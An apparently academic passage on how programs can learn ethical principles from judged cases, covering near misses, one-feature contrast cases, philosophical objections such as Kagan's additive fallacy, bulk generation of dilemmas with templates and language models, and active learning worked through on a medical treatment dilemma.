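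The ranking matters because the definition of a near miss can be loose. For the example of Ian and Kate, GENME accepts 8 of 96 candidates as near misses. In another task, about computer files that a user could delete, it accepts 68 of 80. In both tasks, only one candidate has the closest rank.

GENME explains a finished rule to people, so it can use that rule to decide which examples fall outside the concept. A principle learner is still learning its rule, so a person has to judge each near miss. GENME also selects only from individuals in its database, but a principle learner may need a patient whom nobody has described yet.

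Rabold and colleagues also asked 73 people which explanations they found helpful. In the family task, people chose the general rule in 43% of comparisons, a positive example in 37%, a near miss in 17% and a more distant miss in 3%. These figures show people's preferences, and a learner may still gain more from a near miss than from another positive example.

### One step from a judged case

Duties have ordered levels, so a program can construct near misses for a principle learner directly:

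1. Take a case that someone has judged.
2. Change one feature by one level and keep the others fixed.
3. Discard any description that fits no possible situation.
4. Drop the cases whose verdicts already follow by dominance.
5. Ask a person to judge the rest.

The chemotherapy case is a good place to start, because it lies in the middle of the scales for harm and benefit. There are five ways to move one step from it:

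| Change | Harm | Benefit | Refusal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harm | 2 | 1 | Not fully autonomous | Try again, by dominance |
| More benefit | 1 | 2 | Not fully autonomous | Try again, by dominance |
| No harm | 0 | 1 | Not fully autonomous | Accept, as judged in the virus case |
| Full autonomy | 1 | 1 | Fully autonomous | Accept, by dominance from the antibiotic case |
| No benefit | 1 | 0 | Not fully autonomous | Open |

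The first two changes strengthen the reasons for trying again, so they cannot alter the verdict. The other three weaken those reasons, but earlier judgments already settle the verdict for two of these changes. That leaves one question, about a refusal with some harm and no benefit at stake, which is one of the two cells that MedEthEx's training cases left open. If the answer doesn't settle the other open cell, the program can start from this newly judged case and raise the harm by one level.

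The program must vary the features of the situation, not the duty differentials. Harm at stake counts against accepting the patient's decision and for trying again to change it, so raising the harm by one level changes the differential by 2. If the program instead changed one differential of the chemotherapy case, (2, 2, −2), by 1 in either direction, five of the six resulting triples would not describe any possible patient. Anderson and colleagues note that their scales allow 729 triples, although the dilemma has only 18 cases.

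Writing a story to fit the new numbers can be harder. In the chemotherapy case, the harm of dying sooner and the lost benefit of extra months are the same outcome, so no version of the story can have only one of them. The ethicist needs a different story, such as the refused tetanus booster, but that also changes the illness and the treatment, and either change might affect her verdict.

She can avoid this by writing both cases in the pair from scratch. Suppose a patient with an infected cut refuses an ointment because of a false rumour. In one version the ointment would only stop the infection from spreading, and in the other it would also clear up an unrelated rash. This requires an extra judgment, because the version with the rash has the same numbers as the chemotherapy case. If she gives those two cases different verdicts, the scales omit something that affects her judgment.

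### Hypotheticals in legal argument

Lawyers and judges also vary the facts of a case to test how far a rule extends. *Hypotheticals as Heuristic Device*, by Rissland and Ashley, describes HYPO, a program that does this for disputes about trade secrets in software. HYPO first analyses a set of facts and then generates hypothetical cases close to them.

HYPO changes cases along *dimensions*, which are legally relevant ways a case can become stronger or weaker for one side. Suppose a company has told ten outsiders its secret. Reducing the number to two strengthens its claim that it was keeping a secret, and raising it to a thousand weakens the claim. HYPO can make a case stronger or weaker, push it to an extreme, produce a near miss, alter a near win, or move to a related dimension.

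A principle learner can learn more from an extreme case than from a single-step change. Suppose a learner that has judged only the chemotherapy case changes the refusal to a fully autonomous one. If the ethicist says to accept, dominance settles four of the nine fully autonomous cells. If the learner also raises harm and benefit to their maximum, as in the antibiotic case, and she still says to accept, dominance settles all nine. But the learner learns almost nothing from an extreme case with the expected verdict. For example, hardly anyone would doubt that the worker should try again when severe harm and a large benefit are at stake and the refusal rests on a false rumour.

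HYPO uses hypotheticals as moves in an argument, and *Modelling Legal Argument* (Ashley, 1988) calls its reasoning adversarial. A lawyer looks for hypotheticals that expose weaknesses in the other side's rule. An ethicist helping to build a principle has less reason to look for cases that break it. A mechanical procedure partly makes up for this by generating neighbouring cases that nobody would have chosen for their story.

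### Contrast cases for a neural network

A neural network that classifies moral cases has no written rule to inspect, but researchers can change one feature of a case and see whether the classification changes. The philosopher Marcello Guarini trained such networks on short descriptions in which Jack or Jill kills the other or lets the other die. *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) describes an early version with 22 training cases. Guarini usually included each case twice, with the names swapped, which gave the network evidence that the people's identities do not matter.

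Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, uses a later network and a pair of cases from Judith Thomson's argument about abortion. Thomson imagines that music lovers kidnap you and connect you to a famous violinist to keep him alive. He will die if you disconnect yourself. Many people think you may disconnect yourself but reject abortion after rape, on the grounds that disconnecting allows someone to die whereas abortion kills. Guarini trained the network to reproduce this view by classifying Jill's action as permissible if she allows Jack to die and is thereby freed from an imposed burden, but impermissible if she kills him with the same result.

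In a companion paper, Guarini reports that the training set had 59 cases and the test set 267. Each side of the contrast had 4 training cases and 33 test cases, and the network classified all of them as intended. He then tested the network on cases with parts removed. It classified "Jill kills Jack", with no motive or consequence, as impermissible, although it had not been trained on that case. When he replaced the action with a meaningless input and left only the freedom from a burden, it classified the case as permissible. He concludes that, in this network, killing counts against an action, freedom from a burden counts in favour, and killing has the larger effect on the final output.

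Changing the action does not always change the network's verdict. When the motive is revenge, the network classifies both killing and letting die as impermissible. Anyone who tested it only on revenge cases would conclude that the difference between the two never affects its verdicts, although that difference determines the verdict in the cases about an imposed burden.

### Rachels's pair and Kagan's objection

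James Rachels had drawn that kind of conclusion about morality itself. In his best-known pair of cases, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to gain an inheritance. Jones enters the bathroom intending to do the same, but the child slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Rachels invites us to agree that Smith behaves no worse than Jones, and infers that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. If typical killings are worse, other factors must explain why. Rachels calls this view the Equivalence Thesis in *Killing and Starving to Death* (1979).

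*The Additive Fallacy* (Kagan, 1988) disputes both the inference and the assumption behind it. Rachels assumes that if a feature ever matters morally, changing only that feature will always make a moral difference. This would be true if an act's moral status were the sum of separate contributions from each feature. Kagan argues that features may combine in other ways, so that a feature matters in some contexts but not in others.

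Self-defence shows how this could happen. Suppose an attacker drowns, either because his victim pushes him into a river or because he falls in during the attack and she does not pull him out. Many people would think she acts permissibly in both cases. It does not follow that she may push an innocent passer-by into the river whenever she may decline to pull one out.

The objection is sound for pairs in which the verdict stays the same, because the feature may still matter in other settings. It does not apply to pairs in which the verdict changes. If the feature is the only difference between the two cases, a changed verdict shows that it matters in that setting.

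A principle learner has another reason for caution, because its judges say only which action is better, and a feature can matter without changing their answer. Even if ethical reasons simply added up, a small consideration would not reverse a verdict that rested on a much larger one.

The table gives examples from the treatment dilemma, comparing no harm with some harm against each possible background. It uses only the verdicts that MedEthEx's four judgments determine.

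| Refusal | Benefit | No harm | Some harm | Does harm change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | 0, 1 or 2 | Accept | Accept | No |
| Not fully autonomous | 0 | Accept | Open | Open |
| Not fully autonomous | 1 | Accept | Try again | Yes |
| Not fully autonomous | 2 | Try again | Try again | No |

Harm changes the verdict in one of the six backgrounds and perhaps in a second. A researcher who tested harm only with fully autonomous refusals would wrongly conclude that it never matters. The contrast between the virus and chemotherapy cases falls in the one background where harm clearly changes the verdict. The learner extended the result to cases without benefit, and Kagan's objection also applies to that step.

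Peter Singer's argument about famine relief also depends on a one-feature contrast. Singer compares failing to give with letting a child drown in a pond to save one's clothes. Critics might reply that many other people could help the starving, whereas only you can help the child. *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (Paulo, 2019) explains that Singer answers by changing the pond case so that bystanders are present but do nothing. Your duty seems the same, so Singer treats the presence of other potential helpers as irrelevant. But he tests this only in a case with one child and a single rescue. Other potential helpers might still matter when the need is endless and the question is how large a share each person should bear.

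A changed verdict needs interpretation too, because a feature can influence a judgment when it ought not to. Paulo retells the story of Jan Baalsrud, a wounded Norwegian resistance fighter whom a family was sheltering from the Nazis. The mother decided that they had to surrender him to protect the family and the community. Her son Marius asked what she would want another family to do if he were in Baalsrud's place, and she could not accept that family surrendering Marius. She did not conclude that a stranger's life counts for less. She could find no morally relevant difference between the two young men, so she changed her mind about surrendering Baalsrud.

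A learner that recorded her first answers would have learned a rule that favours her own son, while one that showed her both cases together and let her revise would have learned to protect both men. Contrasting cases can therefore change the judgments they are meant to collect, so designers have to decide whether to show people the two cases together and whether to let them revise their answers.

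### Reasons that change direction

Kagan's objection allows a feature to lose its force in some settings. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further and defends *holism* about reasons, the view that a consideration favouring an action in one case may be no reason for it in another, or even a reason against it. If you have borrowed a book from someone, you normally have a reason to return it to them, but Dancy thinks you may have no such reason if you discover that they stole it from a library.

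Dancy is a moral particularist, which means he denies the generalist view that morality is best understood in terms of principles (*Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016). Critics asked Dancy how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles, and he suggested that neural networks might show how. Guarini built his networks partly to examine this suggestion.

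The procedure for generating contrasts relies on dominance, which assumes that each feature always counts in the same direction. Holism challenges that assumption. If more harm at stake could sometimes be a reason to accept a refusal, a verdict about mild harm would imply nothing about severe harm. The procedure would miss such a reversal because its fourth step drops the cases in which it would appear. In the treatment dilemma, 12 of the 16 verdicts are inferred from the other four. Asking about a few of those 12 would waste some effort if dominance holds, but the learner has no other way to discover that dominance fails.

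Generalists can reply by describing the feature more carefully. Perhaps your reason to return the book is that you borrowed it from its rightful owner, not just that you borrowed it, and this more specific reason always counts in favour of returning it. MedEthEx defines its duties this way. A longer life is usually good for a patient, but extra months of severe pain may not be. The scale for beneficence measures improvement in the quality of life, so a high score always favours treatment. This protects dominance by leaving the person who assigns the scores to decide whether a longer life would benefit the patient.

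Guarini's more moderate reply is that a feature can count in the same direction while its strength varies. Planning to kill the tellers in a bank robbery may make the killing worse, while careful planning in a just war may make killing less bad by keeping it within the laws of war. Killing counts against the action in both cases. Other conditions may cancel a reason altogether, as when the borrowed book was stolen. Guarini argues that a general standard remains useful as long as the list of such conditions is short enough to reason with.

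A principle made of minimums fits this middle position. Harm can be decisive in one clause and have no effect in another, but it can never count in the opposite direction. Guarini's network is only weak evidence that moral reasons behave like this. He calls it "crude, simplistic, toy-like", and he chose both its small vocabulary and the verdicts it learned. Still, the experiment shows that general standards can describe a network trained on such verdicts, so Dancy cannot simply assume that a network would learn without them.

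### The number of backgrounds

If a feature's effect depends on the other features, the learner has to test it against several combinations of their values. In the treatment dilemma, there are six such combinations for harm, six for benefit and nine for autonomy. In each combination, harm and benefit can each rise by one level twice and autonomy can change once, so the 18 cases contain 33 contrasting pairs.

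The numbers rise quickly with more features. With *n* yes-or-no features, each feature has 2ⁿ⁻¹ backgrounds, so there are *n* × 2ⁿ⁻¹ contrasting pairs. The last column of the next table gives the number of judgments needed under dominance if an action is right whenever at least half of the features favour it.

| Features | Possible cases | Backgrounds for each feature | Contrasting pairs | Judgments needed under dominance |
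|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 80 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 5,120 | 462 |

With ten features, the 462 judgments cover the 252 cases where exactly five features favour the action and the 210 where exactly four do. Each case is next to the boundary, so judgments about other cases can't determine its verdict. If Rachels's inference were valid, 11 cases would be enough: a starting case and one for each changed feature. If reasons could reverse direction without any pattern, someone would have to judge all 1,024 cases.

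Some rules take far fewer judgments to learn. If a single feature always decides the verdict, two judgments are enough under dominance, however many features there are. One is about a case where only that feature favours the action, and the other is about a case where every feature except that one does. Full autonomy comes close to this in the treatment dilemma, where one judgment settles the verdict for half the grid. But nobody knows before collecting judgments whether a new dilemma has a rule like this or one that needs hundreds of them.

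## Producing dilemmas in bulk from templates and language models

Few ethicists would want to write hundreds of cases by hand, but a program can produce them with little effort, either by combining features at random or by having a language model (a program that generates text) fill in a template. However, the designer chooses which features can vary, and no number of cases can show the effect of a feature that is the same in all of them.

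### Random combinations in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine used an early large-scale generator of dilemmas. On this website, MIT researchers asked the public what a self-driving car should do if its brakes failed, giving two possible outcomes in each case. In an example from *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, the car can continue and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve into a concrete barrier and kill the man, woman and boy inside.

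The generator combined features at random within set limits. Six main features described the possible victims: whether they were people or pets, how many there were, and their age, gender, fitness and social status. Three others were whether the car had to swerve, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were obeying the signals.

*Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* reports that the site had collected over 30 million answers from more than three million people by October 2017. But *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* notes that each visitor saw only 13 cases. A system that learns principles from more than 13 answers therefore has to combine those of people who may hold different moral views.

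Random combination also changes many features at once. The two sides of the example differ in age, obedience to the signal, whether the victims are passengers, and whether the car swerves, so a choice to spare the passengers could rest on any of the four. With millions of answers, researchers can estimate how much each feature matters on average, but a feature that looks weak on average can still decide some cases, as harm does in the treatment dilemma.

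None of the nine features describes how likely each death is or who caused the brakes to fail. Another 30 million answers would therefore give no guidance on whether a small risk to many people is worse than certain death for one. Researchers have since reused the generator to test language models. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* generated 50,000 cases, a number limited by the cost of computing and of querying the models.

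### Causal templates filled in by a language model

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) used a more structured generator in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*. They built their set, OffTheRails, to test language models rather than to teach a rule, and it has 50 scenarios with eight versions each (400 items).

Each scenario follows a template that specifies what causes what. GPT-4 fills in the details: a person, an action, a harm, a good outcome, and other possible causes of the harm. In one scenario an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which will improve its facilities but temporarily deprive residents of a place they love. The template varies three features:

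| Feature | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the harm | The harm is a necessary means to the good outcome | The harm is a side effect |
| Avoidability | Without the renovation, residents would keep the park | The city has ordered construction, so they would lose it anyway |
| Action or omission | Noor renovates the park | A colleague renovates it and Noor does not prevent this |

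GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish a means from a side effect when it generated both together, so Fränken and colleagues asked for them separately and supervised that stage. A program then assembled the remaining versions from the parts without further supervision.

GPT-4 had produced mild and severe harms, and mildly good and very good outcomes. In a first check of their strength, 80 people rated them on a seven-point scale. People rated the severe harms 1.42 points worse than the mild ones, but the very good outcomes only 0.69 points better than the mildly good ones. Converting GPT-4's labels directly into duty levels would make these two steps equal.

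In the main experiment, 100 people judged 80 items from ten scenarios, all with mild harms and benefits. Each item received 20 ratings of whether the action was permissible. People rated actions as less permissible if the harm was a means (by 0.09 points) or avoidable (by 0.24 points). Fränken and colleagues also expected harmful actions to seem less permissible than harmful omissions. They report no credible effect, but by their estimate people rated actions as slightly more permissible (by 0.08 points, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.15).

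The template may explain this result. It turns Noor's action into an omission by adding a colleague who does the renovating, so the two versions differ in more than one feature. Fränken and colleagues suggest that people may judge failing to stop someone else differently from failing to intervene in a natural course of events. They also suspect that readers assumed somebody else would renovate the park if Noor did not, which would blur the contrast between avoidable and unavoidable harm.

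A principle learner that records only the template's three features gets just eight distinct cases from the 400 items, because every scenario is repeated with the same eight combinations of those features. The repetition helps only when verdicts on the same combination contradict each other, which indicates, as in GenEth, that a feature is missing.

### Features named by experts

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed a way for experts to choose the features. They started from 33 requests for legal advice that people might send to an AI system, many of them from an online legal forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data and shows advertisements asks what the company's legal strategy should be.

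In six online workshops, twenty legal experts discussed what would affect their view of a suitable answer. For the game company, they named where it operates, whether children play the games, what data it collects, what its terms of service say, and whether its advertisers also collect data. GPT-4 then received a case, one of these features, and the number of variations to write. For the advertisers, it wrote versions in which they collect no data, collect data separately, or collect it separately and share it with the company.

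These three versions form a scale, so a principle learner could apply dominance to them. The wording of the terms of service has no such order, so a verdict on one wording would not settle any others. The variations also change what the owner asks. The original question is an open one about strategy, whereas the question in all three new versions is specifically about privacy, advertising rules and user consent. If people judged the original differently from a variation, either the new question or the other change could be responsible.

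In the last stage of the proposal, members of the public rate five kinds of response to each case, ranging from a refusal to a detailed answer, and correct cases that make no sense. Feng and colleagues had not yet decided how to tell when they had enough judgments. They intended the judged cases mainly as precedents for an AI system, so the method need not produce an explicit principle. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), whose author has since begun working with the team, this approach is attractive because people may agree about particular cases even if they cannot agree on general principles.

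### Requests that set two values against each other

A generator can also start from a list of values and produce situations in which they conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this on a very large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They wanted to find faults in model specifications, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave.

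Zhang and colleagues took 3,307 values that other researchers had identified in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a user's request that could not fully satisfy both values, then two more versions, one strongly favouring each value. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. After removing refusals and incomplete outputs, they had over 410,000 requests. The 150,000 pairs are fewer than 3% of the about 5.5 million that 3,307 values can form.

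Twelve models answered the requests, and Zhang and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value. In a subset of about 300,000 requests, at least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models disagreed on more than 70,000.

Disagreement between models proved useful for finding faults. Zhang and colleagues used three language models as judges to check five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. All five broke it, or possibly broke it, in 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and 5.1% of those on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Some of these requests exposed contradictions in the specification. For example, it tells models to assume the user has good intentions but also to withhold dangerous information, which can be hard to do together when the user may be a genuine researcher.

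The generating models refused many requests to write about dangerous topics, so real biological and chemical risks are underrepresented. A principle learner trained on these cases would have little evidence about some of the gravest harms. It would also need verdicts on which value a model should have favoured in each case, because the scores only record which one it did favour.

Other large sets also test models. *Right vs. Right* (2024) used two language models to write 1,730 dilemmas between conflicting values. *MoReBench* (2025) pairs 1,000 scenarios with over 23,000 expert criteria for what reasoning about them should include or avoid. A principle learner could reuse the situations, but somebody would first have to describe each one as a choice between two actions and judge which action is better.

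### Checking that the duties really conflict

A language model can produce a story that reads like a dilemma but has an easy way out. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested for this with a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. A language model translated each story into a premise and two duties. A story passed if each duty was compatible with the premise but the two duties could not both hold.

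In the first batch, 101 of the 130 generated dilemmas passed. Another 20 failed because the person could fulfil both duties, and the remaining nine had faulty translations. Dilemmas that a language model extracted from four classic novels passed slightly more often (156 of 185).

The solver checks only the translation, so it cannot catch mistakes the model made in translating the story. It also treats every duty as absolute. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues point out that this leaves no way to express that preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a promise, which is the kind of judgment a principle learner needs. The check can therefore remove poor cases before anyone judges them, but it cannot supply a verdict or detect a compromise that the translation leaves out. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) treats finding such alternatives as a separate task.

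### Learning rules from generated cases

Few of these sets have been given to a program that learns explicit rules. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) come close in *Morality is Contextual* with COMETH, a system that learns which circumstances make an action acceptable. They chose six types of action, including euthanasia, stealing and lying for personal gain. They produced 50 scenarios for each type, using GPT-4 and their own rewriting, then asked 101 people whether they blamed, supported or felt neutral about what the person did. Each scenario received about 17 verdicts.

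For each type of action, COMETH groups scenarios that drew similar patterns of verdicts. A language model then lists features that distinguish the groups, such as explicit consent to euthanasia, and the system learns how much weight to give each feature. Its predictions matched the majority verdict about 60% of the time. The same language models matched it only about 30% of the time when asked directly, but that baseline is easy to beat, since random guessing among three answers would score about 33%.

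People can inspect COMETH's weights, but they do not form a principle in the sense used here. COMETH predicts a verdict on one action without comparing that action with an alternative. Its weights are also more like the scheme that Anderson and colleagues rejected for MedEthEx than like a list of clauses.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) produced rules in plain English, starting from photographs of everyday scenes in homes and offices. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model that can interpret images, suggested a dangerous change to a scene, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then wrote several contexts for the new picture, with desirable and undesirable instructions for each, and rules to prevent the undesirable ones. For example, picking up the chainsaw to cut a table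 leg might be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler clearing the dining table. One resulting rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.

Sermanet and colleagues combined such rules into lists called constitutions and used a language model to refine them. The model invented a situation in which a rule would give the wrong result, amended the rule to handle it, and repeated this until it found no more counterexamples. The amendments raised one constitution's agreement with human judgments from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best constitution reached 84.3%.

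This resembles how a principle learner revises a clause after a counterexample, but with a weaker guarantee. A principle learner can check mechanically that its clauses fit every judged case, whereas another language model has to interpret an English rule such as "minimise harm" each time, and its interpretation can vary.

### Stories that resemble one another

Language models tend to repeat the same ideas. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports an extreme example: half of 20,000 generated stories contained lighthouses. The instruction quoted with its sample story was "write a story", so a template would probably produce more variety, though it would control only the details it specifies.

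*Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) attributes repetition across batches to a lack of memory. The model starts each batch with no record of the earlier ones, so it keeps producing its most probable ideas. Making its word choices more random does not help much, because this varies the wording more than the ideas.

Zhang and colleagues found that different models favoured different topics, so they divided the writing among three. They converted each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far apart the lists were. About 300,000 of the 410,000 requests were far enough apart to count as distinct, but the threshold was low. In one pair at about the minimum distance, both users are parents wondering whether to take a start-up job with 70-to-80-hour weeks. Both have two young children, one of whom wants a parent to coach soccer,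 and remember a father who was always working. Zhang and colleagues' stricter estimate is that at least 150,000 requests concern different topics or express different opinions on similar ones.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found less cause for concern. They compared samples of 25 from the generated dilemmas and the four novels, and found a similar spread of meanings. The generated sample involved 31 distinct values, while the literary sample involved 25. But four novels are a narrow standard of comparison, and *Les Misérables* alone supplied 88 of the 185 literary dilemmas.

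These measures compare texts rather than the duty differentials that a principle learner compares. A hundred cases about patients who live in lighthouses could still cover every combination of harm, benefit and autonomy. A hundred varied stories could all involve severe harm and a fully autonomous refusal, and give the learner no more information than one of them. Repeated duty differentials damage a learned principle more than repeated story details do, and measuring the distance between texts will not detect them.

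Designers can avoid it by listing the combinations first and writing a story for each. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) builds a test set for models in a similar way. It combines four lists, covering moral tensions, relationships, areas of life and complicating factors, and has a language model write a dilemma for each combination. It then keeps only the dilemmas on which three model judges disagree strongly. Anderson and Anderson, by contrast, admit only cases on which ethicists agree. Filtering for disagreement would bring in more cases that are nearly balanced, provided people and models find the same cases difficult.

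A generator can also look for cases where rules give different results. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) gives a language model two versions of a policy and requests three scenarios that comply with the first but violate the second. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares several formal translations of the same legal provision and has a language model describe situations in which their results differ. Ten provisions yielded 148 such cases, some of which revealed ambiguities in the law and others mistakes in a translation. Each case distinguishes at least two rules, so none is redundant in the way GenEth's hay-bale verdict was. But this method can't expose a mistake that all the rules share, because they all give the same wrong result.

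### Verdicts supplied by a model

Researchers who generate cases in bulk often let a language model judge them too, because nobody can judge 400,000 cases by hand. In the robot study, Gemini wrote the instructions, labelled them as desirable or undesirable, and wrote the rules in the same step. The training set for the constitutions contains 288,421 instructions and no human labels. Sermanet and colleagues did collect human labels for testing, and even their best constitution disagreed with people on about 16% of the test questions. But if Gemini systematically misjudges some kind of situation, its rules are likely to contain the same mistake, and the test will reveal the mistake only if it includes that kind of situation.

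Verdicts also depend on which model does the judging. Zhang and colleagues' three judges assessed the same 5,000 responses against the same specification. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, while OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted a response that omitted both topics, since it contained no falsehoods, but another considered the omission itself inaccurate. A principle learner would acquire a different rule about honesty depending on the judge.

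A model's verdicts can become more consistent without becoming better, so a designer cannot rely on stable answers as a sign of sound ones. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small language model by having it write arguments about dilemmas and rewarding those it judged strongest. Afterwards, reversing the order of the options changed its answer in 6.6% of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%. But when each person in a conflict told the story, the model was almost as likely as before to side with whoever was telling it. Its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The training rewarded good arguments rather than correct verdicts, so this is indirect evidence about labelling.

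Researchers have tried to make model judges more representative. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared human and model judgments on 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum and found that the models drew on a narrower range of values than people did. Giving the models profiles of human values improved their alignment with people by 64.3% and increased the diversity of their values by 13.1%. Building the profiles requires human judgments, so this method reduces the work people have to do but doesn't eliminate it.

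*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead had one model play 12 interpreters with different ways of reading rules, and used their disagreements to find and revise unclear wording. Seven people then checked whether the revisions had changed the rules' meaning. The 12 interpreters can expose an ambiguity, but they may all miss the same moral considerations, because one model plays them all.

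A principle learner needs model verdicts less than these projects do. Morlat and colleagues obtained roughly 5,000 human verdicts from only 101 people, and a learner that uses dominance may need far fewer. Designers could generate thousands of stories, sort them by duty levels, and ask people only about the combinations that are still undecided.

If a language model assigns those levels, however, it can influence the rule even when people supply every verdict. One of COMETH's scenarios reads, "A farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night." The language model listed an "armed attacker" among the scenario's features, but the sentence shows only the farmer to be armed. If the label refers to the stranger, the model has invented a fact that could justify the shooting, and the learner will treat people's verdicts as judgments about self-defence against an armed man.

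## Asking about the case that best separates the remaining rules

A program can generate thousands of cases in an afternoon, but every judgment takes up somebody's time. A learner can manage with fewer judgments by choosing the cases itself. It keeps track of the rules that fit every judgment so far and asks a person about a case on which those rules give different verdicts. The answer eliminates some of the rules, and the learner picks its next case to separate the rest. Computer scientists call the set of remaining rules the *version space* and this way of learning *active learning*.

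A question about a case on which all the candidates agree is wasted, at least if the person gives the verdict they predict. *On the Discrimination Power and Effective Utilization of Active Learning Measures* (Rodler, 2017) uses the term *discriminating query* for a question where each possible answer would rule out at least one candidate. It also allows for candidates that predict neither answer. One explanation of why a car won't start may have no bearing on whether its lights work, so checking the lights could never rule that explanation out. Similarly, a principle can fail to give a verdict on a case if none of its clauses applies to either action. For simplicity, the calculations below assume that every candidate gives a verdict on every case.

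### The expected information in an answer

Suppose the learner gives each candidate rule a probability of being the right one. For a case in the treatment dilemma, let *p* be the total probability of the candidates that favour trying again. The expected information from asking about the case is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. An answer with probability *p* gives −log₂ p bits, so an unlikely answer is more informative, but the learner gets it less often. The formula averages the information from the two answers, weighted by their probabilities. The result is 0 bits when all the candidates agree, 0.47 when one answer has a probability of 10%, 0.81 when it has 25%, and 1 when the candidates are evenly split.

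If all the candidate rules are equally likely, the best question is the one that divides them most evenly. A perfectly even split rules out half of them whatever the person answers, so ten such splits would narrow 1,024 rules to one. Hocquette and Muggleton (2018), in *How Much Can Experimental Cost Be Reduced in Active Learning*, trace this halving strategy to Tom Mitchell's 1978 doctoral thesis.

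### Halving the rules for the treatment dilemma

Each of the 18 cells in the treatment grid has two possible verdicts, so without any assumptions there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible rules. Assuming dominance reduces the number to 175.

This number can be derived from the nine combinations of harm and benefit. For each combination, 0, 1 or 2 of the two autonomy levels lead to "accept", and if the count is 1, the worker accepts only the fully autonomous refusal. Dominance then requires that the count never rises as harm or benefit increases. Mathematicians call such an arrangement of counts a plane partition in a 3 by 3 by 2 box. MacMahon's formula for the number of these partitions multiplies (i + j + 1)/(i + j − 1) over all *i* and *j* from 1 to 3, which gives 175.

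Twenty of these rules require the worker to challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous even when no harm or benefit is at stake. A principle made of minimums can't express these twenty without contradicting itself. The counts below include them because dominance between grid cells does not exclude them.

The four cases that split the 175 rules most evenly each put 110 on one side and 65 on the other, for an expected 0.95 bits of information. The next table starts with one of them, a refusal that is not fully autonomous, with some harm and no benefit at stake. It then follows the halving strategy, taking the answers from MedEthEx's published rule. Where several cases split the remaining rules equally well, it uses one of them.

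| Question | Harm | Benefit | Fully autonomous? | Rules for accepting | Rules for trying again | Answer | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | No | 110 | 65 | Try again | 65 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | Yes | 35 | 30 | Accept | 35 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | No | 15 | 20 | Accept | 15 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | Yes | 7 | 8 | Accept | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | No | 3 | 4 | Try again | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | Yes | 2 | 2 | Accept | 2 |
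| 7 | 2 | 2 | Yes | 1 | 1 | Accept | 1 |

Seven answers identify the rule. A teacher who already knew it would need only four judgments, the answers to questions 1, 3, 5 and 7, which fix the whole grid by dominance. All four are *boundary cases*, where the smallest change in one feature flips the right verdict. Sixteen of the 18 cells are boundary cases, because changing the autonomy level usually flips the verdict, but these four are the only cells that dominance can't settle from judgments about other cells.

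The learner asked three questions that the teacher would have skipped, all about fully autonomous refusals. It worked up to the most severe case in steps, whereas the teacher goes straight to that case because she knows the answer will be "accept". The severe case is a poor first question for a learner that considers all 175 rules equally likely, because only 20 of them give the answer "accept", so the expected information is 0.51 bits.

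That changes if the designer has good reason to expect respect for autonomy to prevail. Suppose she gives those 20 rules half the probability. The severe case then provides one bit of information, and the answer "accept" leaves 20 rules instead of 175. Halving can then finish in four more questions, five in total. If she is wrong and the ethicist says to try again, the question removes only 20 of the 175 rules.

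Some rules take longer to find than the published one. Seven yes-or-no answers have only 2⁷, or 128, possible patterns, too few to distinguish 175 rules, so any questioning strategy needs at least eight answers for some rule. Certain rules need even more. Under one of them, the worker adds the levels of harm and benefit, adds one point if the refusal is not fully autonomous, and tries again if the total is at least three. Five cells score exactly three and five score exactly two. The learner cannot use dominance to infer the answer for any of these ten cells from the others, so it needs ten judgments under any questioning strategy.

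For the published rule, the alternatives compare as follows.

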